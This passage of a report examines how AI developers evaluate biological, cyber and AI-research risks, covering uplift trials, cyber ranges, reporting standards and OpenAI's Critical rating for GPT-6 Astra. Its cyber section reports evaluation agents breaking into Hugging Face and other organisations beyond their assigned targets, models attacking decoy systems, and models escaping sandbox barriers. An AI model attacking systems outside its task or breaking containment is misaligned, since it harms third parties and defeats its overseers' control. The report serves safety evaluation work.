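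The remedy is to settle the rest of the analysis as early as the indicative threshold. Before anyone sees a result, the developer should write down the number of runs, the reasons for excluding a run, the main score and the rule for combining tests. It can then lodge this plan with an outside body, a step scientists call *pre-registration*. If it later finds a good reason to change the plan, it should report both the original analysis and the new one. Deciding in advance when to stop is especially important, because if testers keep adding runs until they like the score, the resulting interval can mean very little.

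### The case for judgement

Many experienced evaluators would say that focusing on intervals is a mistake, because chance is rarely the largest source of error. About 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, and two harnesses gave Astra scores 36 points apart. A narrow interval around a score from a bad test makes the score look more trustworthy than it is. An expert who reads fifty transcripts may notice that a model gets the hard part of a task right but fails for a trivial reason, which the formulas in this section would not reveal. The science is also young, so a rule fixed in advance may turn out to be a bad one.

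This is largely right about where the errors come from. A confidence interval shows the least uncertainty a result could have. But evaluators still need statistics to avoid explaining differences that are only noise, such as the jump from three successes to six. Commercial pressure is also hardest to detect in matters of judgement, because a developer can always find a sincere reason to give a worrying score less weight.

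*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests a reasonable compromise. It accepts that developers may have good reasons to weigh evidence as a whole, and asks them only to publish in advance an indicative set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than expected. Developers can still change their minds as they learn more. Experts can likewise write down before the test what they expect and what would surprise them.

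### What a report must disclose

STREAM, the reporting standard behind that comparison, lists 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, research, civil society and AI companies. For each criterion, a report can earn no credit, half credit or full credit. These are the disclosures that matter most for judging a result:

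| What to disclose | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Number of questions and runs, and how testers chose any subset | To calculate the uncertainty and spot a selective sample |
| Exact model version, and which safeguards were active | To tell whether the results apply to the released model, and whether refusals lowered the score |
| Prompts, tools, computing limits and any extra training | To judge how much more an attacker could get out of the model |
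| Human baseline, with participants' skills, time and incentives | To tell whether a score is high or low |
| Intervals, with their confidence level | To separate real differences from luck |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer registered them beforehand | To check that the tests could have gone against the developer |

Under STREAM, a report should also state how long the safety team had to consider the results before release and whether its members disagreed. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and include that body's confirmation in the report. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a report could meet every criterion even if the test it describes is useless.

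The comparison of the o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports used 23 criteria, counting each set of alternatives as one. At least one report partly met 16 of the criteria, but none met the other seven. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. The last two omissions are particularly serious, because a reader needs both pieces of information to evaluate a rule-out argument.

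For the Virology Capabilities Test, Google reported confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores but no confidence intervals. Without human scores for comparison, Google's results looked less worrying. The researchers compared Google's six chemical and biological results with published expert scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

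Three reports from 2025 can't show how well companies report now, and the researchers had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) still found systematic gaps across 635 benchmarks and 5,816 models, although it covers AI testing in general. Some outside testers report more fully. SecureBio, for example, stated that it had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filter on biological content turned off. Its published principles also commit it to saying publicly when its access to a model was too limited for a proper assessment.

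## Biological and chemical weapons: measuring help to people

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for known biological and chemical weapons describe what someone with little training could do with a model's help. Testing the model alone can't show this, because the person may ask the wrong questions, misread a good answer or ruin the experiment through poor lab technique. Testers therefore gather several kinds of evidence. The least demanding are written questions, which they can put to every new model, and the most demanding are laboratory trials, which take months and need a hundred or more volunteers.

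### Written questions and laboratory procedures

Written tests cover facts and experiments that have gone wrong. Experts average 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic used that average as its threshold for concern when it tested Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but an older model had already exceeded it, so the company considered the test saturated. Developers usually publish a new model's test results in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, gives a score of 58%.

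A high score shows that a model can answer a well-put question from a specialist who has already noticed what matters in the experiment and described it in the right terms. A novice may not be able to do either. Small differences in score also mean little. When Anthropic updated its software for this test in 2026, Claude Opus 5 went from three points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 to four points behind.

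Longer tests have the model plan a laboratory procedure from start to finish, using search tools and biology software. On two such virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score under 50% as ruling out the ability described in its threshold, and a score over 80% as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, with five attempts allowed. These tasks can show that a model knows the facts but can't put them in order. They don't show whether the procedure would work, because nobody carries it out. Anthropic plans to retire a related DNA design test for a similar reason. Its automatic grader can pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that might.

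### Expert red-teaming

Specialists can follow up on a surprising answer, which a fixed test doesn't allow. Biosecurity staff from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days testing Opus 4, both with and without its safeguards. They found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a biological weapon, but the model also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Instead of setting a pass mark, Anthropic asked the experts whether releasing the model without stronger safeguards would meaningfully raise the risk.

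Panels like this are small, and their members can disagree widely. Three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while the third gave it 0, the score for help no better than a textbook or a simple web search. With only three people, we can't tell whether the third expert asked poor questions or saw something the others missed. Chemistry also generally gets less attention than biology. In 2025 Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes.

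Red-teaming also relies on experts, who are the wrong people to test a threshold about novices. Experts know what to ask and notice mistakes, so they may get more out of a model than a novice would. But they may underrate how useful a novice would find explanations of things they themselves learned years ago.

### The planning trial behind the Opus 4 decision

For Opus 4, Anthropic also ran an uplift trial with novices. Groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had ordinary internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans.

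| Group | Average score | Uplift (score ÷ control score) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

In its threat analysis, Anthropic set the acceptable limit at an uplift of 2.8 and the start of significant additional risk at 5. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but the company judged it too close to the limit to rule the ability out. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine members, a rough 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from 1.8 to 3.6, which extends above the limit and supports the company's caution.

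The upper figure had a different problem. The control group scored 25%, so even if everyone using the model had written a perfect plan, the uplift would have been only 4, not 5. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was impossible too, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. A small pilot with the control group would reveal this kind of mistake before the trial begins.

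Everyone in the trial, with or without a model, made at least one critical error. Anthropic also acknowledges that written plans are a much weaker proxy than real work because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence.

The company nevertheless gave Opus 4 its stronger protections, called ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that company policy required them for any model not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold, and that the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 actually needed them. Sonnet 4 did worse on the planning trial and the virology tasks, and kept the ordinary protections. In July 2025 OpenAI, also as a precaution, treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run code, as High in biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice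 cause severe biological harm.

### A randomised trial in a laboratory

Neither company had evidence from a large trial in which novices did the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial so far, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to a group with access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the usual safety filters.

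All participants first had four hours of training in using AI models. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, four hours a day, five days a week. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which stood in for making a virus from its known genetic code.

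The researchers registered the trial in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, was one of the two funders. It had a seat on the advisory board and input on parts of the design, but no authority over the design.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
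| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Kept cells alive | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Kept cells alive, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Typical task, estimated afterwards | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

On the main outcome, the groups differed by one person. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but only its advantage on the cell task among regular attenders was statistically significant. It also succeeded at the cell task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

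Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a *post-hoc* analysis, meaning one they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. If the assumptions of the analysis are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%.

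### Why the trial settles so little

The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference between the groups at a success rate this low. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. Subject experts and skilled forecasters, surveyed separately, expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to do so. The internet group's rate was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%. A new trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled success rate.

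These results therefore do not show that AI models gave novices no help. The main result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it from 6.6% to 17%. The second possibility would mean about a hundred more successes among a thousand determined novices. The pooled estimate uses more of the data, but its interval still includes both no effect and a rise of two and a half times. It is fairly good evidence that the models of that summer did not have a tenfold effect on ordinary laboratory tasks.

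The result also fits the planning trial better than it first appears. The models available to participants included Opus 4, whose uplift of 2.53 on written plans lies just inside the interval for laboratory tasks. This agreement is only weak evidence, because one figure compares grades and the other compares success rates.

The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of 2026. Participants had only mid-2025 models, and GPT-5 arrived after more than half the sessions were over. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, mistakes that newer models may no longer make. Hong and colleagues point out that specialised biology tools released since then make fewer such errors, and warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. People may also get better at using AI, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

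Some obstacles will change more slowly, since a better chatbot still can't do the physical lab work. But no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to be public, so anyone who applies the figure of 1.4 to a current model is assuming that a year of progress made no difference.

### The dispute over hands-on skill

Sceptics argue that written tests exaggerate the danger because laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by practice and can't easily write down. The laboratory trial gives them some support. Models of that generation beat experts on written biology tests, yet only four of the 77 people using them completed the core sequence. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them,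 while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* also concludes that existing tests are not strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to develop such weapons, and that they arguably miss important physical obstacles.

The best reply comes from the same trial. The researchers had expected keeping cells alive to be hard because it relies on tacit skills such as sterile technique, but more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher or a chatbot. Far fewer people than expected completed the DNA task, which depended heavily on choosing the right sequences and reagents, where the models' advice was often wrong. At least part of the gap between written tests and laboratory results therefore came from bad information, which a better model can correct.

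Some experts Anthropic surveyed also think people overstate tacit knowledge as a barrier. Attackers might have longer than eight weeks, or a friend with laboratory training, though they would also have to find the equipment and materials that the trial provided. Some possible attackers already have the skill. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

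The sceptics' argument doesn't show that a model is safe. Epoch AI considered Anthropic's precautions for Opus 4 largely justified because the tests made the danger plausible. A more useful experiment would compare trained and untrained people, each with and without a model. If hands-on skill is the main barrier, the model should help trained people much more. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI on the cell task, but nearly all their participants were beginners, so the comparison had little chance of detecting a difference.

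### Claude Opus 5.5: known weapons but not novel ones

The argument about hands-on skill matters less for novel weapons, which Anthropic covers in a threshold called CB-2 (CB-1 covers known weapons). The team described in CB-2 already includes recent PhDs and lacks only a world-leading specialist, so testers have to judge whether a model could replace that specialist.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2 abilities. The CB-1 judgment is again precautionary. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1, so it assumes that its strongest ones do. The CB-2 judgment is based on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model across the tests, and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying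 in it.

Most of the evidence is therefore about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic lists four weaknesses: few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, misplaced confidence in technical details, and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Red-teamers found that the model gave optimistic plans and played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Some of its figures were guesses, and others were wrong by a factor of ten or more. It tended to return to the same design however people prompted it. The biology experts gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4, the rating for insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist.

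One exercise points the other way. Five teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with someone skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an invented disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepts that generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise, and that specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed technical problems the model had missed. This result is uncomfortably close to what CB-2 describes, although designing a defence on paper is a much smaller task than developing a weapon from start to finish. All five teams had the model, so the exercise can't show how much of the generalists' success was due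 to it.

Most of the red-teamers used a version of the model without safeguards, and Anthropic says the weaknesses may be more pronounced in that version. If so, the tests understate the released model's ability, which weakens the rule-out argument. The model also readily revised its plans when challenged, so testers should find out how much of the problem remains when a second model challenges it.

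An outside commentary, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human evaluations. An automated test of RNA design compares models with 57 people. The model had a budget of one million tokens, worth about $50, and the reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times as many resources. They also object that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the biological and chemical findings. Opus 5.5 also lacked such an assessment, since METR (2026) tested it only for its effect on AI research.

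Anthropic has become less confident that its models lack CB-2 ability. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* described ruling out CB-2 for Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The company thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which might have crossed the 2025 threshold for state weapons programmes. In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 also lacked CB-2 ability, and it reached the same judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Mythos 5.1 was modestly better than Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 differed modestly from Mythos 5.1. Small gains can add up, so Anthropic should regularly test its models directly against leading specialists.

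A finding that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-2 might have changed fairly little for its users. Anthropic has promised that, at that level, it will extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models, and will identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and share them with policymakers. It has already released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards it applied to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

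## Cyberattack: testing models on networks and software

Testers can get closer to the dangerous act in cybersecurity than in biology, because a model can attack computers that the testers own. OpenAI's cyber thresholds also mostly describe attacks that a model carries out itself, so testing them doesn't require volunteers. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it removes bottlenecks to launching attacks on a larger scale, for example by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

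A model reaches Critical if it can find *zero-days* (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working *exploits* (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for them without human intervention. *Hardened* systems are set up to resist attack. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

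| Kind of test | What the model must do | Part of High it addresses | Part of Critical it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | Break into a small system through a planted weakness | Separate skills only | Separate skills only |
| Search for flaws in real software | Find a flaw, write an exploit, or both | Automated discovery and exploitation | Zero-day exploits for many hardened systems |
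| Cyber range | Attack a simulated network in many steps | Complete operations against reasonably hardened targets | Novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |

### Puzzles and software flaws

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, a model must find a hidden piece of text called the flag. A model that produces the flag has almost certainly broken in or cheated, so a program can do most of the grading. Like other easy proxy tests, these puzzles are useful mainly for ruling out an ability, and they are now too easy even for that. No model could complete AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company has retired both tests it used to assess High capability, an internal set of puzzles and a benchmark called CVE-Bench, because they are saturated.

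Tests on real software vary in how much help they give the model. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and supplies a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it. The model gets partial credit for progress and full credit if it runs its own code in any of five attempts. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. ExploitGym has 869 challenges, including flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and in many other programs. It gives no partial credit and counts only attacks through the intended flaw. Astra scored 42.4% on it, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

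OpenAI suspects that leaked answers raised Astra's perfect ExploitBench score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test, which is better evidence of its ability than the perfect score.

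Tests that supply the flaw don't measure whether a model can find one, which is half of what the Critical threshold describes. FrontierCyber, a test by the security company Irregular, measures this by giving the model an objective and current software and hardware with no planted weakness.

### A 32-step attack without defenders

AISI's first cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network in which the model must steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues group into nine milestones. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens.

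Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had finished in 6 of 10, though these are too few runs to establish that the success rate had risen. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower focuses on industrial equipment, so it is closer to the attack in Heron's threat model. The earlier version had failed it, but AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure didn't show how well it could attack the industrial ones. Testers can avoid this problem by starting some runs partway through an attack.

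Neither range has anyone watching the network, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching and stopping the attack at each of 32 steps, independently, only 19% of otherwise successful attacks would get through. A model that succeeds in six of ten undefended attempts would then succeed in about one of nine. The real figure could be higher if a model told about the defenders took fewer and quieter steps, or lower if it was bad at hiding.

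The ranges therefore don't test whether a model can get into a network, stay hidden, or finish before a security team can respond. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. That result falls short of OpenAI's Critical threshold because the targets weren't hardened. It may even fall short of the part of the High threshold that covers complete operations, depending on how much protection "reasonably hardened" implies.

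### A hardened network

AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It simulates a research company with separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines. The goal was to gain administrative control of the research domain. AISI planted no route to that goal, unlike the designers of most such tests.

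AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed; an infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

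| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

Sol's results show that a model's success on an undefended range can say little about how it would do on a hardened one. OpenAI reports that Sol completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, slightly more than the newer Mythos Preview did. A tester who had only that range would have rated Sol near the top of the scale, with little room left to measure a more capable model.

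Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a real network. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. Software protected individual machines, but no security team was on duty to investigate an alert or disconnect a machine.

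Another test suggests that the missing security team matters. In a set of short challenges reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra's average success rate at evading detection was 52%, compared with Sol's 51%, while its success rate at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was 100%, compared with Sol's 85%. Astra seems to be much better than Sol at breaking in but not at hiding, though the whole set has only 22 challenges. The NCSC says the Zero Energy results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But it also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and plenty of organisations have no capable security team.

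### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's 2026 cyber determinations show how a developer's evidence can change as a model approaches a threshold. The first came in February, when OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) counts it as the first model to be treated this way.

GPT-5.6 Sol also stayed at High. OpenAI reported that the model could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. This is a proper argument for ruling out Critical, because OpenAI specified which part of the Critical definition the model didn't meet. AISI's later test supports the argument, since Sol never completed Zero Energy.

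On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It cited recent internal tests and expert assessments, but didn't name the tests or publish any scores. This was reasonable for a warning, because the company could start tightening its security straight away, and outsiders who doubted the claim lost little by waiting for the evidence.

Twenty-five days later, on 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days after that it published the system card. The most important evidence was a set of long tests against real software, including a browser and an operating-system kernel. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the problem). They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but they were not allowed to give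 it ideas or steer its research.

Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several unknown flaws in the kernel and gained full control from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for finding and exploiting flaws, to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical too. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. It also helped produce working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These numbers are stronger evidence of the scale at which the model can be used to find and exploit flaws than of its ability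 to do so independently, because they don't show how much of the work the researchers did.

### Whether the evidence matches the wording

To make the evidence for Astra's Critical rating easier to judge, the table breaks down the threshold's wording. It covers the part about zero-days, which OpenAI mainly relied on, and the evidence available in early September.

| Wording | Evidence | Fit |
|---|---|---|
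| Functional zero-day exploits | Working attacks on a browser and a kernel | Strong |
| "Without human intervention" | Experts gave no ideas, but did ask for the second browser attack | Strong |
| "Hardened" | Public release of the browser and a hardened kernel; no success for Irregular against fully hardened targets | Mixed |
| "Many" critical systems | Two systems described in detail, plus Irregular's finds in databases, browsers and phones | Weak |
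| "All severity levels" | Severe flaws found, but no breakdown by severity | Unclear |

Irregular's results are the strongest evidence against the rating. Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, and found zero-days in widely used products. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra's successful browser attack ran with an important protection switched off, so it would not have been enough to take over an ordinary browser.

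Differences in elicitation may explain the conflict. OpenAI's experts let Astra work for more than a day with dozens of subagents, and a failure in Irregular's tests doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. The threshold also doesn't define "hardened", which may mean something stricter to Irregular than to OpenAI, so both companies could be right.

The threshold's requirement of "many" is harder to satisfy. An attacker who can break a current browser and a hardened kernel in under two days each could probably do the same to other systems, since these are among the most closely studied programs in the world. That is a sensible inference, but OpenAI stated it as a finding that Astra "meets" the threshold. A more accurate statement would have been that Astra had met the threshold on the systems tested and that OpenAI expected the result to hold more widely. The error, if it was one, led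 to stronger safeguards, so it is much less worrying than the opposite mistake. Even so, a number fixed in advance, such as five successes on ten named kinds of system, would make the next determination easier to check.

OpenAI's two accounts also differ on how many flaws the model used to take over the operating system. *Path to Astra* says it combined several, while the system card says it used one. The rating doesn't depend on the number, but outsiders can't inspect the exploit and must rely on OpenAI's descriptions.

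Zero Energy later provided evidence for the other way a model can reach Critical, which is to carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. The models received only an objective, and AISI saw them form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial* reports that AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's rating. The test matches the threshold well but not completely, because the goal was narrower than the threshold suggests, the setup error meant the models did not have to break in from outside, and all the successes were on one network.

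### When a test reaches real systems

In a cyber test, evaluators instruct a model to break into networks or software, usually with the model's safeguards turned off, so the model is at its most dangerous during the test. If its assigned target is too hard, it may attack the computers that run the test as an easier way to get a good score.

OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though the company was not their assigned target. Outside investigators have since examined what the agents did. Astra was not involved. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but those safeguards offer little protection during evaluations because testers remove them. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had also breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

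Developers and outside testers have since changed the conditions of such tests:

- OpenAI moved its higher-risk testing into isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools, and encrypted the stored copies of Astra.
- It now monitors all use of tools by Astra models, in training and evaluation as well as in products. The monitors can alert staff who have the power to stop a run.
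- An updated version of ExploitGym keeps the test offline throughout and doesn't let the model install new software while it works.
- AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off and monitored the models separately to keep them within the test. Irregular also tested Astra without public internet access.
- OpenAI undertook to give outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk work.

OpenAI also turned the incident into a test of whether a model tends to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. It added decoy systems to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Without its production safeguards, Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model may leave a decoy alone because it recognises it as one. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures in its alignment tests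 doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

Testers therefore still need to contain a model that behaves well, and containment is getting harder. OpenAI built a test called Sandbox Bench from software similar to the outer layers of its internal systems, such as programs that read files or filter network traffic. Sol broke through one of the 22 targets and Astra through ten. OpenAI says its security also relies on stronger barriers behind these layers. A tester with only one barrier around a model like Astra should assume that the model can get past it.

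Stricter conditions also make the results harder to interpret, because a model that scores badly offline might do better in real use, where an attacker can look up documentation and download tools. Testers can partly make up for this by putting manuals and common tools inside the test environment before a run. OpenAI's expert-led tests instead kept web access and had people supervise, which gives a more realistic result but depends on the supervisors noticing trouble in time.

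Tests on real software create another hazard even if nothing escapes, because a successful run gives the tester a working attack on a product still in use. OpenAI and Irregular report the flaws they find to the software's maintainers and withhold the technical details until the maintainers have had time to fix them. When one model produces hundreds of findings, the maintainers may not be able to keep up. OpenAI sent proposed patches with the 304 critical Linux findings it disclosed in November. Before the first run, a developer should arrange who will receive the findings and who will guard the exploits in the meantime.

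## Automated AI research: measuring a speed-up

Thresholds for automated AI research mostly describe how much a model speeds up its developer's own work, so the developer has to measure itself. If models help build better models, new abilities could arrive faster than anyone can test them or prepare safeguards. OpenAI warns that people might then struggle to keep control of the system. Anthropic expects that all the other threats in its policy could then develop very quickly.

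### What counts as a speed-up

| Threshold | What has to happen | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Nothing stated |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | A generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time, sustainably for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
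| Anthropic, substitution | Models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost | Its current research staff |
| Anthropic, acceleration | AI progress at double the rate, plausibly due in large part to automation, and likely to accelerate further | The rate expected, and the fastest extended rate seen, without significant help from AI |

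A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it meets either indicator, and Anthropic's threshold if it meets either condition. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of a fifth of the time, which implies that a new generation took about twenty weeks in 2024.

A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the lagging indicator comes too late, because about three years of progress could accumulate before it is met. That is right if "several months" means seven, since seven months at five times the old pace would produce 35 months of progress. The leading indicator could give an earlier warning, but OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman", so a company that wanted to keep training could argue for a long time about what the word means.

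### From 9 times to 81 times

Anthropic explains "double the rate" as two years of ordinary progress in one year. In its example, a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, so its effective compute grows 9-fold. Two years of this growth would multiply effective compute by 9 × 9, or 81, so doubling the rate means 81-fold growth in a single year, not 18-fold.

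The example also shows how hard the threshold is to reach if AI speeds up only the research. If computing power still triples, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year to reach 81. That is three years of ordinary improvement (3 × 3 × 3), so research would have to go three times as fast to make overall progress go twice as fast.

Doubling each researcher's output would fall well short of this. At best, it would fit two years of algorithmic improvement into one, a 9-fold gain. Multiplied by the usual tripling of computing power, that gives 27-fold growth, which is 1.5 times the normal rate of progress. The real gain would probably be smaller, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run and the easiest improvements tend to come first. If doubled output made algorithms improve only 1.5 times as fast, total growth would be about 16-fold and progress about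 1.25 times as fast as normal.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools only kept AI progress steady. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its former rate without the tools. By keeping it steady, they would have doubled progress relative to that slower rate, but the trend might stay level. The company wants to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement and admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

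### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work a model can do by itself. The calculation has five steps:

1. Collect software tasks of very different lengths, most of which a program can grade.
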